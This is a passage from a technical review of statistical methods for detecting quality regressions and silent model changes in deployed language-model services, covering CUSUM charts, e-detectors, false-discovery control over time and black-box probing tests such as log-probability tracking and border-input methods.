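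The earlier list of 10,000 slices includes nine near-copies of each original slice. If nothing has changed, about 100 of the 10,000 will have p-values below 1%. The standard deviation of this count would be about 10 if the slices were independent, but it is about 31 because they pass or fail in groups of ten. The score at this cut-off alone would exceed 3.2 about one time in seven, and searching over all cut-offs would produce still more false alarms.

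The permutation test solves this problem if the operator records the higher criticism or Berk–Jones score after each shuffle instead of the largest fall.

Calibration can change the result considerably. Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to the activity of 3,571 genes in two types of leukaemia. Calibrating with simulated normal data gave a p-value of about 0.00005, but calibrating with shuffled real data gave about 0.01. They shuffled each gene's values separately, which avoids assuming normality but also breaks any correlation between genes. With overlapping slices, such shuffles would understate the chance variation.

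Jin and Ke describe another approach, innovated higher criticism, which uses the correlations to reduce noise. It multiplies the list of results by the inverse of their correlation matrix before calculating p-values. In effect, this subtracts from each result the noise it shares with other results. If results come in pairs with a correlation of 0.6 and only one of each pair is affected, the signal-to-noise ratio rises by 25%. The method works less well for overlapping slices. They share affected requests as well as noise, so the subtraction also removes some of the signal.

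Qiu (2025), in *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation*, derives the large-sample distribution of higher criticism for correlated tests, which had been largely an open question. The result applies to ordered tests whose dependence fades with distance along the sequence, but slices usually have no natural order. Qiu also finds that leaving the smallest p-values out of the search over cut-offs causes a severe loss of power when affected tests are very rare, while leaving out the larger ones causes a slight loss when affected tests are less rare.

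### Small counts

Higher criticism also assumes that p-values can take any value between 0 and 1, which isn't true for small slices. In a paired replay with a 3% flip rate, a typical healthy slice has three flips, so its p-value in a McNemar test can't be lower than 1/8. Small p-values are therefore rarer than the method assumes, which lowers both the false-alarm rate and the power.

Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, developed a version of higher criticism for counts. It compares two samples over many categories, with an exact binomial test for each. They had word frequencies and disease reports in mind, but the categories could also be slices, and the counts failures before and after a change.

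Their results depend on whether the typical count is well above or well below log N, which is about 7 for 1,000 slices. The running example has about ten failures per slice in each window, so it falls between the two cases. A slice with 20 requests would have about two failures, which is closer to the low-count case.

For β = 2/3, r at the detection boundary is about 2.4 times as high with low counts as with high counts. Higher criticism also keeps its theoretical advantage over Bonferroni up to a β of about 0.92 with low counts, compared with 0.75 with high counts. Donoho and Kipnis considered adding random noise to the p-values so that they could take any value, but found that the test had slightly more power without it. Without the noise, the critical value should come from simulated or shuffled counts.

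### Ways to gain power

Better data usually helps more than a better way of combining p-values. The following changes all raise the signal-to-noise ratio in the affected slices or reduce the number of unaffected slices.

Collecting four times as many requests per slice in each window halves the standard error, so a 6.4-point drop amounts to 3 standard errors instead of 1.5. The probability that Bonferroni-corrected tests detect at least one of ten such drops then rises from about 20% to 92%.

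A longer record of the old version's performance makes rare, weak effects easier to detect, because half of the noise in a comparison of two equal windows comes from the old version. Donoho and Kipnis show that, with high counts, the value of r at the detection boundary is twice as high when both samples are noisy as when one is known precisely. In the running example, a long record would lower the boundary from 6.4 to about 4.6 points. With exact tests against a known failure rate, Bonferroni's power for ten 10-point drops would be about 88% instead of 66%. This only works if the old success rates were stable, because an outdated baseline would itself look like a change.

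In a paired replay with a 3% flip rate, an operator who tests only slices with at least nine flips would find each of the ten 10-point drops about half the time and would almost always find at least one. Testing all 1,000 slices instead would lose much of this gain.

Testing fewer slices can increase power if the operator has good reason to expect trouble in particular ones. For example, a change to the handling of non-English text justifies a separate test of the non-English slices. Testing only a set of 100 slices that includes all ten affected ones raises Bonferroni's power for 10-point drops from 66% to 91%, but testing the wrong slices would miss the regression entirely.

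If the ten affected slices are ten topics in the same language, pooling them into one group for testing would detect a 6.4-point drop about 91% of the time, even after correcting for 100 such groups. Pooling would hide the regression if the affected slices were scattered over ten different groups.

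## Monitoring many slices continuously

The tests described so far compare two fixed sets of responses. A live service produces new responses all the time, and a regression can begin on any day, so the operator has to keep testing.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose an operator tests each day's traffic with a 5% false-alarm rate. If nothing changes and the days are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm after n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after two weeks, 79% after 30 days and 99% after 90. Correcting for the number of slices doesn't solve this, because it covers only one day's tests. Testing all the data since the release each day, instead of only that day's data, just slows the rise in this probability, because the test statistic keeps fluctuating by chance and eventually crosses any fixed cut-off.

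Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show the effect in a simulation of 100 data streams over 400 time steps. (A stream is a series of observations from one source, such as the scores from one slice.) One method they tested applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% at every step. When no stream changed, about 5% of runs showed a false alarm at each of steps 100, 200 and 400, but 91% showed one at some point.

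Continuous monitoring therefore needs different measures of error. The average run length (ARL) is the average number of observations between false alarms. The daily test has an ARL of 20 days. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm it causes. Raising the alarm threshold lengthens both.

### The CUSUM chart

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, for quality control in factories. It adds up the evidence for a change and starts again from zero whenever the evidence points the other way. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the recursion as

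Wₙ = max( 0, Wₙ₋₁ + log( f₁(Xₙ) / f₀(Xₙ) ) ), starting from W₀ = 0.

Here f₀(Xₙ) is the probability of the latest observation if nothing has changed, and f₁(Xₙ) is its probability after the change. The operator raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b.

For a fall in the success rate from 90% to 70%, a failure adds log(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 and a success subtracts 0.25. Eight responses might give:

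| Response | Change | W |
|---|---|---|
| Success | −0.25 | 0 |
| Failure | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| Success | −0.25 | 0.85 |
| Success | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| Failure | +1.10 | 1.69 |
| Failure | +1.10 | 2.79 |
| Success | −0.25 | 2.54 |
| Failure | +1.10 | 3.64 |

The first success leaves W at zero because W cannot go negative. Without that floor, a long healthy period would build up a large negative total, which a regression would have to cancel before causing an alarm.

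For a threshold b, the average run length (ARL) is at least e^b, so setting b = log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 guarantees an ARL of at least one million. Starting from zero, the statistic reaches this threshold after 13 failures in a row, or after a longer stretch with an unusually high failure rate.

When the ARL is large, the delay is approximately

log(ARL) / I,

where I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount that one observation adds to the evidence after the change. For the affected slice in the running example,

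I = 0.3 × log(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.9) = 0.154,

so the delay is 13.8 / 0.154, or about 90 requests. On average, 90 requests to the affected slice contain 27 failures and 63 successes, which together add about 13.8. No method can do much better. Among all rules with the same ARL, CUSUM has the shortest delay in the worst case, provided that the operator knows both success rates.

### One chart per slice or one for the average

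The affected slice receives one request in 1,000, so the service handles about 90,000 requests before the alarm. The next table gives the delay for smaller drops and for the average over all requests. Each chart is designed for the drop in question and has an ARL of one million by the formula.

| What the chart follows | True fall | Delay in the slice's requests | Delay in all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
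| Affected slice | 20 points | 90 | 90,000 |
| Affected slice | 10 points | 310 | 310,000 |
| Affected slice | 5 points | 1,130 | 1.1 million |
| Average over all requests | 0.02 points | – | 62 million |

The last figure is far larger than the interval between the chart's false alarms, so the formula no longer applies. A more exact calculation for a chart that actually raises a false alarm every million requests gives an average wait of about 670,000 requests after the regression. An alarm from this chart is almost no evidence of whether the service has changed. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore sets the goal of detecting a change much faster than the ARL.

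Each slice chart counts only its own slice's requests, so a chart with an ARL of one million raises a false alarm about once per million requests in that slice, or once per billion requests to the service. Together, the 1,000 slice charts raise about one false alarm per million requests to the service, the same rate as the chart for the average, but they detect the 20-point drop after only 90,000 requests.

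Reducing false alarms adds little delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL. Raising each chart's ARL from one million to one billion lengthens the delay from 90 to 135 requests. False alarms can also be much rarer than the guarantee suggests. In one of Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulations, the threshold guaranteed each of 50 charts an ARL of about 2,400. This suggests a false alarm from the group about every 50 steps, but the average interval was over 1,000 steps. An operator who can simulate the unchanged service can therefore use a lower threshold.

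All these delays count scored responses. If the operator scores only one response in ten, the service handles 900,000 requests before the alarm.

### Combining evidence when several slices change

If a regression affects several slices, combining their charts may let the operator detect it before any single chart reaches its threshold. There are three main ways to combine them.

- **The maximum.** The operator watches the highest chart. This is the same as running separate charts with one threshold, and it identifies a slice as well as raising the alarm.
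- **The sum.** The operator adds up W over all slices. Small rises in many slices then count together, but so does the noise from the healthy ones.
- **Mixture and thresholded statistics.** These reduce or remove the contribution of slices with weak evidence before adding.

A mixture statistic by Xie and Siegmund assumes that each stream changes with probability p. If Eₖ is the evidence for a change in stream k since some candidate date, the statistic is

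Σ log( 1 − p + p × exp(Eₖ) ),

and the procedure uses the date that gives the largest total. With p = 10%, a stream with evidence of 1 contributes 0.16 and a stream with evidence of 6 contributes 3.7. The stronger stream therefore counts 23 times as much instead of six times.

In the running example, the sum would be a poor choice because the total of 1,000 healthy charts typically varies by about 30, so a single affected chart at 13.8 would not stand out. The maximum works well because only one slice is affected. But Tartakovsky and Spivak (2023) point out in *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* that the maximum performs poorly when many streams change.

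Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared the methods on 50 streams, with thresholds set to give an ARL of about 1,000. The table shows the average detection delay, in steps, when the mean of the affected streams shifted by 0.4 or 0.75 standard deviations.

| Method | 5 streams shift by 0.4 | 25 streams shift by 0.4 | 5 streams shift by 0.75 | 25 streams shift by 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of CUSUM charts | 44 | 27 | 16 | 10 |
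| Sum of CUSUM charts | 37 | 8 | 13 | 3 |
| Xie and Siegmund's mixture | 34 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Chan's version of the mixture | 44 | 9 | 11 | 4 |

The mixture was fastest when a tenth of the streams changed, and the sum was slightly faster when half did. The maximum and the sum had an advantage in this test because they used the true size of the shift, while Xie and Siegmund's method had to estimate it. But in runs with 25 smaller shifts, both mixtures raised an alarm before the change about 9% of the time, compared with 3 to 4% for the other two, even though all four had similar ARLs.

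Halme and Koivunen kept the total strength of the change fixed and spread it over 1, 25, 50 or all of 100 streams. Mixture and thresholded statistics were the fastest methods when the change was concentrated in one stream. As it spread to more streams, they lost some of their advantage over a method that estimates all the shifts together and shrinks them towards zero. An operator who doesn't know how widely a regression will spread could run one statistic of each kind and divide the false-alarm allowance between them.

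### E-values, e-processes and e-detectors

The original form of CUSUM requires the exact probabilities before and after a change. E-values give similar guarantees with weaker assumptions. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. An alarm that goes off when the e-value reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 1/20, or 5%.

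One way to build an e-value is to treat each response as a bet against the claim that the slice is healthy. A failure multiplies the stake by 3 and a success multiplies it by 7/9. These are the likelihood ratios from the CUSUM example. At a 90% success rate, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1,

so nobody can expect to make money while the slice is healthy. At a higher success rate, the average is below 1. The bet is therefore valid for any success rate of 90% or more.

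An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose expected value in an unchanged slice is at most 1 whenever the operator stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the data. The product of the multipliers so far is an example. The probability that an e-process ever reaches 20 in an unchanged slice is at most 5%, so the operator can check it after every request.

This works well when the possible change has a known date, such as a release, but badly when the change comes later. In a typical run of 1,000 healthy requests, the stake shrinks by a factor of e^116. The affected slice would then need about 760 extra requests to recover the loss.

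An e-detector avoids this by placing a new bet at every observation. If Lₙ is the latest multiplier, two common versions are

- Shiryaev–Roberts: Mₙ = (Mₙ₋₁ + 1) × Lₙ
- CUSUM: Mₙ = max(Mₙ₋₁, 1) × Lₙ.

One kind of e-detector adds up the bets from all possible starting dates, and another keeps only the best one. If nothing has changed, the expected value of an e-detector when monitoring stops is at most the expected number of observations. Raising an alarm when the e-detector reaches b therefore gives an average run length (ARL) of at least b observations before a false alarm.

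*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that e-detectors also limit early false alarms. The probability of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t/b. A long ARL alone doesn't guarantee this. For example, a rule that raises an alarm immediately half the time and otherwise waits two million requests has an ARL of about one million.

E-detectors also help when the size of the drop is unknown. A chart designed for a 20-point drop takes about 740 requests to detect a 10-point one, instead of 310, and will usually miss a 5-point drop. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that a weighted average of e-detectors is still an e-detector, so the operator can average several that suit different drops. If the operator averages three, the best one needs at most three times as much evidence to raise an alarm, which adds about seven requests to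 the delay for a 20-point drop.

### False discoveries over time

An operator with many charts may want to limit the false discovery rate (FDR) among the slices they report. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that this conflicts with having a finite ARL. If no slice ever changes, a finite ARL means that an alarm will still come eventually. Every slice reported at that first alarm is a false discovery, so the FDR at that moment is 100%, however long the wait.

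Keeping the FDR below 5% at every possible stopping time therefore requires a procedure that, in an unchanged service, has at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm. Such a procedure has to require stronger evidence as time passes, so it takes longer to detect late changes. One such procedure uses e-processes and divides a total weight of 1 among all possible starting dates, giving date j a weight of 1/(j(j + 1)). Its detection delay grows slowly but without limit the later the regression begins. For the affected slice in the running example, the delay would be at most about 180 requests if the regression began after 10,000 requests in that slice, and 240 if it began after a million.

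Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise that they call error over patience. It divides the error rate by the expected length of monitoring:

error over patience = largest possible value of [ FDR when one stops / expected number of steps before one stops ].

The maximum is taken over all stopping rules and all patterns of changes. If this ratio is at most α, the FDR is at most α × H for any rule that stops within H steps on average. To keep the FDR below 5% over H steps, the operator sets α to 0.05/H. The allowed FDR grows with time, so the procedure can keep a constant threshold and detect late changes as quickly as early ones.

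Their procedure, e-d-BH, applies the Benjamini–Hochberg idea to e-detectors, one for each of the K slices. It finds the largest r for which the rth largest value is at least K / (α × r), then reports the r slices with the largest values.

Suppose each of the 1,000 slices in the running example receives one request per step, and the operator wants an FDR of at most 5% in any report within 1,000 steps (one million requests). The threshold for reporting a single slice is 20 million, and the affected slice reaches it after about 109 requests to that slice. If ten slices regress together, the threshold for reporting all ten is 2 million, and they reach it after about 94 requests each. If nothing changes, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 million requests across the service.

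Slices can overlap, provided that each e-detector remains valid given the information from all the others. This could fail if scores arrive at different times. For example, if the Swahili chart receives its scores a day before the health chart, it will include results for Swahili health questions that the health chart doesn't have yet. Updating all the charts together avoids the problem.

A simpler version, e-d-Bonferroni, uses the threshold K/α for every slice and limits the expected number of false reports. As with a single batch of tests, the two versions differ only when several slices are affected.

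### How the procedures performed

Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested the procedures on 100 simulated streams. The mean of the affected streams shifted by half a standard deviation at step 101. They targeted an error rate of 5% over 400 steps. The last two columns give the average number of steps from the change until the procedure was reporting 80% of the affected streams at the same time.

| Procedure | Runs with a false alarm if nothing changed | Delay with 10 affected streams | Delay with 50 affected streams |
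|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Separate charts, each with an ARL of at least 8,000 | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| SHEREF | 6% | 77 | 68 |

*Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) introduces SHEREF, which divides each Shiryaev–Roberts value by the elapsed time, then applies a similar rule. This limits the FDR at any time fixed in advance, but not at the first alarm. SHEREF has shorter delays than e-d-BH because its threshold is lower before step 400.

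The stopping rule mattered even more for the method from the start of this section, which applies a 5% limit at every step. When half the streams changed at step 251, this method had already raised a false alarm in 81% of runs. The FDR in its first report was 82%, while e-d-BH's was 2%. Dividing the 5% limit by 400 lowered the FDR to 0.5%, but the first report then came 39 steps after the change, compared with 29 for e-d-BH.

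Methods that assume a probability distribution for the date of the change can be faster if that distribution is right. In a simulation that drew the dates from the assumed distribution, one such method had an FDR of 4% and reported its first changes after 26 steps, compared with 53 for e-d-BH. When the change was fixed at step 251, the method's FDR rose to 92%. This is a serious weakness because an operator rarely has a reliable forecast of when regressions will begin.

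e-d-BH kept its advantage over e-d-Bonferroni with extreme values, correlated streams and counts that depended on earlier counts. e-d-BH also helped when a second group of streams changed 100 steps after the first, because streams already on the list lower the threshold for others. A fault that spreads from server to server could produce this pattern. But at least a tenth of the streams changed in these comparisons, so the results do not show a benefit for a regression confined to one slice in 1,000.

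### Drifting baselines and daily cycles

The false-alarm guarantees depend on an accurate baseline. If a slice's normal success rate is really 88%, a chart that assumes 90% raises false alarms about 40 times as often. Errors of this size are common when the operator estimates the baseline from only 100 requests, since the standard error is 3 points. Reducing it to half a point takes 3,600 requests. A simpler precaution is to assume a baseline of 88% for a slice that seems to be at 90%. Detecting a fall to 70% then takes about 120 requests instead of 90.

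The baseline can also move after the operator has measured it. Xie (2026) notes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that prompts, users and the documents a model retrieves all change during deployment, so a fixed baseline may become inadequate. Updating the baseline from recent traffic prevents some false alarms, but it can also hide a slow regression. If quality falls by a point each month and the baseline follows, the chart may never raise an alarm. The operator can reduce this risk by also keeping a chart with the original baseline.

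Daily cycles are easier to predict, so if harder requests arrive at night, the operator can use a different baseline for each hour. Tartakovsky and Spivak's theory covers streams whose normal behaviour changes over time and whose observations depend on earlier ones, provided that a statistical model describes this normal variation.

Another solution is to run the old and new versions at the same time. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes canary tests, which randomly assign users to the current software or a new release and compare counts of events such as errors. A busy evening then affects both groups alike. If the two versions receive equal traffic and are equally good, each failure is equally likely to come from either, whatever the baseline. After the fall in the running example, 75% of failures in the slice would come from the new version. An e-process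 can test for this difference by multiplying the stake by 1.5 after each failure of the new version and by 0.5 after each failure of the old one.

With this protection, the test would need about 530 requests in the slice instead of 90, at the same alarm threshold of 13.8 on the logarithmic scale. It also works only while the old version is still running, and it misses faults that affect both versions.

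*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix uses continuous tests of this kind to stop faulty software releases automatically. A canary test over many slices could use the procedure in *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (Bartroff and Song, 2013), which stops sampling each slice once there is enough evidence to decide. It limits both the FDR and the expected fraction of slices judged unaffected that are in fact affected. The procedure assumes that each slice is either affected or unaffected from the start, so it suits testing a new release better than watching for a fault that could begin at any time.

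### Repeated requests from one user

If a chart treats every request as independent, one user can trigger an alarm. If a user retries a failing prompt 13 times, W rises from zero to above 13.8, although the operator has learned about only one prompt.

The operator can treat each user's requests over a day as a single observation. If a fraction x of them fail, the multiplier

7/9 + (20/9) × x

equals 3 when all of them fail and 7/9 when none do. Its expected value is at most 1 if the expected failure fraction is at most 10%, given everything observed so far. It doesn't matter how strongly one user's requests are correlated with each other. *E-detectors* (2022) covers bounded scores like this as well as simple successes and failures, so the same approach works for a judge's graded scores.

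This chart follows an average over users instead of requests, so a heavy user counts no more than a light one. It also has fewer observations, which slows detection. If the affected slice contains 100 requests from five customers, the chart updates five times instead of 100. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* likewise treats the device as the unit in a canary test of streaming software. It found that adjusting for other measured variables shortened the test, so a similar adjustment could recover some of the lost speed here.

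### New slices and uneven traffic

Slices receive requests at different rates, and new slices appear when users find new uses for a model. Ramdas describes an "exposure clock" that counts the samples collected instead of the time elapsed. A slice with ten requests a day then uses up its false-alarm allowance a hundred times more slowly than one with 1,000. Detecting a regression also takes proportionally more days. At ten requests a day, the 90 requests needed to detect a 20-point drop take nine days to arrive.

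With SHEREF, slices can join or leave during monitoring, as long as the total at any time stays below a fixed maximum, which replaces K in the threshold. Lee and colleagues tested it on 100 active streams over 30 steps, replacing each stream as soon as the procedure detected a change in it. With a 10% FDR limit, SHEREF made 795 detections on average, compared with 648 and 415 for two earlier methods. Its FDR was at most 1.3% at every step. The simulation used the true distributions before and after each change. An operator would have to estimate these, and a new slice has no history to estimate them from.

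The decision to add a slice can depend on past data but not on future observations. If an engineer creates a slice because of failures already seen, the slice's chart has to start at zero and use only later requests, which serve as the holdout.

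## Detecting that the served model changed before quality scores move

Most of the methods so far need a score for every response. Another kind of test takes fewer resources. It repeatedly sends the same few prompts, or probes, to a service and checks whether the distribution of its outputs has changed. Most such tests don't judge whether the outputs are good.

These tests are especially useful to customers of a hosted model, because a model's name doesn't reliably identify what is running behind it. OpenAI returns a label called system_fingerprint with some responses to help customers notice changes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) analysed 69,600 readings of this label for six model names over two months. None of the six had a stable label, including dated versions, which should stay fixed. Operators already know when they release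 a new version, so the tests mainly help them find unintended changes, such as a misconfigured server.

### Comparing samples of text

The usual baseline is Model Equality Testing. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked a service and a trusted copy of the same model to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts, with about ten continuations of up to 50 tokens for each extract. They measured the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions where both had the same token, then calculated

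average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

Gao and colleagues' test measures the difference between two models' outputs, which should be close to zero if the models are the same. It had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models that add a hidden watermark to their text. In summer 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints, each a single model served by one provider, and found that 11 differed from the Llama models that Meta had published.

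The test also detected fine-tuning (further training) on computer code, even though the probes came from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning usually alters weights used for every prompt, so a probe can reveal a change even if it isn't in the slice that got worse.

### Log-probability tracking

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token, so a value of −0.69 means 50%. Some services return these values for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them as follows:

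1. Send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record the log-probabilities.
2. Repeat this to collect two sets of readings, one from each period.
3. If a token is missing from a reading, give it the lowest value in that reading.
4. Average each token's log-probability within each set. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two sets, taken over all tokens.
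5. Calculate a p-value with a permutation test, which shuffles the readings between the two sets.

The shuffling accounts for numerical noise. GPT-4.1's log-probabilities for "x" fluctuated around their averages throughout two weeks of readings, so a test for exact equality would have raised constant false alarms.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered copies of a model by fine-tuning it on 1 to 512 conversations, removing some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one (0.5 for guessing).

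| Method | AUC | Smallest fraction of weights removed that gave an AUC of 0.9 | Yearly cost of sending every probe once an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | 1/2 | $146 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the model. The lead over the algebra questions in overall AUC is within the margin of error, but the difference in cost is enormous. (The costs use GPT-4.1's prices. At one request an hour, a set of ten readings takes ten hours to collect.)

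Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 live endpoints for more than four months. They compared each day's 24 readings with the next 24 and flagged a shift only if it was large and far outside the endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. None of the four providers named in the paper confirmed a change; two did not reply, and two declined to give details.

The main limitation is access. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

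### Prompts on which two tokens tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the output text. It uses "border inputs", prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the response.

Suppose that only two tokens are possible. The model gives each a score, and the first token's score is higher by g. At temperature τ, the model chooses the first token with probability

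p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/τ)).

If an update changes g by a small amount Δ, p changes by about p(1 − p)Δ/τ. The standard deviation of a single answer is √(p(1 − p)), so the signal-to-noise ratio per answer is

√(p(1 − p)) × Δ / τ.

When the tokens are tied, p is 1/2 and the ratio is Δ/(2τ), which grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If one token is clearly ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks so quickly that the ratio falls to zero. For example, changing g from 0 to 0.02 raises p from 50% to 50.5% at a temperature of 1, but from 50% to 88% at a temperature of 0.01. If g starts at 1, the model gives the same answer almost every time at a temperature of 0.01, before and after the update.

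Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and noise from the serving system produce them. B3IT finds border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It then collects 50 reference answers for each of five border inputs.

Each later check collects three new answers per prompt and measures the total variation distance between their token frequencies and the reference frequencies. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If a prompt's reference answers are split evenly between two tokens and the model has not changed, the distance averages about 0.25, because three answers cannot split evenly. If the model changes and always returns the same one of those tokens, the distance is about 0.5.

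On TinyChange, this time with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best earlier method that used only output text reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

In a search of 131 commercial endpoints, 73% had at least one border input among the first 1,000 prompts. Chauvin and colleagues had earlier monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One matched Together AI's public changelog, which showed that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The researchers counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days, so they would miss a fault that engineers fixed in less than four days.

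### Auditing one behaviour with a tolerance

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, ICLR 2025) describes a test for changes in a particular behaviour, such as toxicity. The test gives the same prompts to an old and a new version of a model and scores each response from 0 to 1 for that behaviour.

A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier prompts which scores are more typical of the old version. For the next prompt, with an old score b and a new score b′, the audit multiplies a running stake by

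(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

The tolerance ε is the largest difference between the two versions that the auditor will accept. The difference is the highest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If the difference is no larger than ε, the expected multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The stake is therefore an e-process, so the auditor can check it after every prompt.

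Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to remove its safety training and saved ten versions along the way. With its tolerance set to zero, the audit detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, each using up to 2,000 prompts. It needed only hundreds of prompts to detect versions that had changed more.

In a translation test, the tolerance was the difference made by adding example translations to the prompt. The audit distinguished Llama 3 8B from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly all runs after 100 prompts. Aya was the better translator, so the audit had detected an improvement. An auditor still has to look at the scores to tell whether a change is for the better or worse.

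Richter and colleagues say the audit is not designed for highly isolated changes. If behaviour is scored only as success or failure, the regression in the running example creates a difference of less than 0.0002. The smallest non-zero tolerance in the toxicity experiments was 0.0038, about 19 times as large, so an audit with that tolerance would not detect the regression. With zero tolerance, the audit would need millions of prompts, as the paired test on the average does.

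### Changes that do no harm

Suppose a fine-tuning update causes the 20-point drop in the running example. Log-probability tracking might detect the update with 20 one-token requests, ten before it and ten after. But it could raise the same alarm for an update that improved every slice.

Several real alarms had causes that need not affect quality. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which compares sets of 800 short responses, usually every few hours. When it flagged an endpoint run by Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In the log-probability study, one endpoint's tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the service had made a superficial change to how it converted tokens to text.

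In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) check whether a reseller is serving the advertised model by sending five simple multiple-choice probes, 250 requests in total. The method usually detected a substitute, but for some models even minor changes to the settings triggered an alarm although the model was the same.

The size of a change in a model's outputs is only a rough guide to its effect on quality. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of endpoints on a coding test, the distance between their outputs explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. Some pairs had very different outputs but almost equal accuracy, often because both endpoints failed most tasks in different ways.

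An alarm narrows down when the change happened. The operator can compare scored requests from before and after that time, slice by slice, instead of waiting for a chart to detect a drop with an unknown starting date. This works poorly if alarms go off constantly. Stability Monitor flagged almost every check of one model at the provider DeepInfra in November 2025. Leshin and colleagues note that routing requests across different hardware can make it hard to tell a new change from permanent instability.

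### Faults that affect only some requests

The 2025 routing error at Anthropic affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for most of August. If each probe independently has a 0.8% chance of meeting such a fault, the probability that n probes all miss it is 0.992ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the tester needs

n = log(0.05) / log(0.992) ≈ 373 probes.

| Method | Requests in one check | Average number of hits | Chance of at least one hit |
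|---|---|---|---|
| B3IT | 15 | 0.1 | 11% |
| Log-probability tracking, one day of hourly readings | 24 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Model Equality Testing, or Miao and colleagues' test | 250 | 2 | 87% |
| Stability Monitor | 800 | 6.4 | 99.8% |

One hit is enough only if the symptom is unmistakable, such as a Thai character in an English answer. Otherwise the normal responses dilute the evidence. Miao and colleagues write the distribution of responses from a service that sends a fraction π of requests to another model as

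(1 − π) × normal distribution + π × other model's distribution.

Suppose the normal model answers "7" half the time and the faulty one never does. If the faulty model produces π = 0.8% of the answers, the frequency of "7" falls from 50% to 49.6%. Detecting this drop with 80% power would take about 190,000 answers in each period. Log-probability tracking has a similar problem, because one faulty reading in a set of 24 moves the average by only 1/24 of that reading's shift.

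Probes may also not be independent. If a service keeps sending one account's requests to the same server, thousands of probes from that account could all miss the fault. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the configuration can also vary by region, account tier and request path. An operator can send probes directly to every type of server instead of relying on chance, but these probes bypass the router, so they can't reveal a routing error.

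Probes miss some faults no matter how many the tester sends. A typical probe is a short prompt in a new conversation. It would never have triggered the Claude Code bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, because that bug began only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Probes sent to the API would also have missed the length limit in Claude Code's system prompt, because the API did not use that prompt.

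To cover such cases, the operator has to send probes through the product itself, with its real system prompt and settings, and include scripted sessions that pause, resume and run for many turns. Each script needs its own reference responses, and the operator has to think of the triggering condition in advance.

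## Confirming a suspected regression with few labelled responses

An alarm points the operator to a suspect slice, subgroup or date. Withdrawing a version on an alarm alone is risky, because the judge behind the alarm makes mistakes and the search may have found a chance pattern. To confirm the regression, the operator needs labels, meaning verdicts reliable enough to base a decision on. These usually come from human experts and sometimes from a stronger judge, so they are expensive.

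### Screening with a cheap judge

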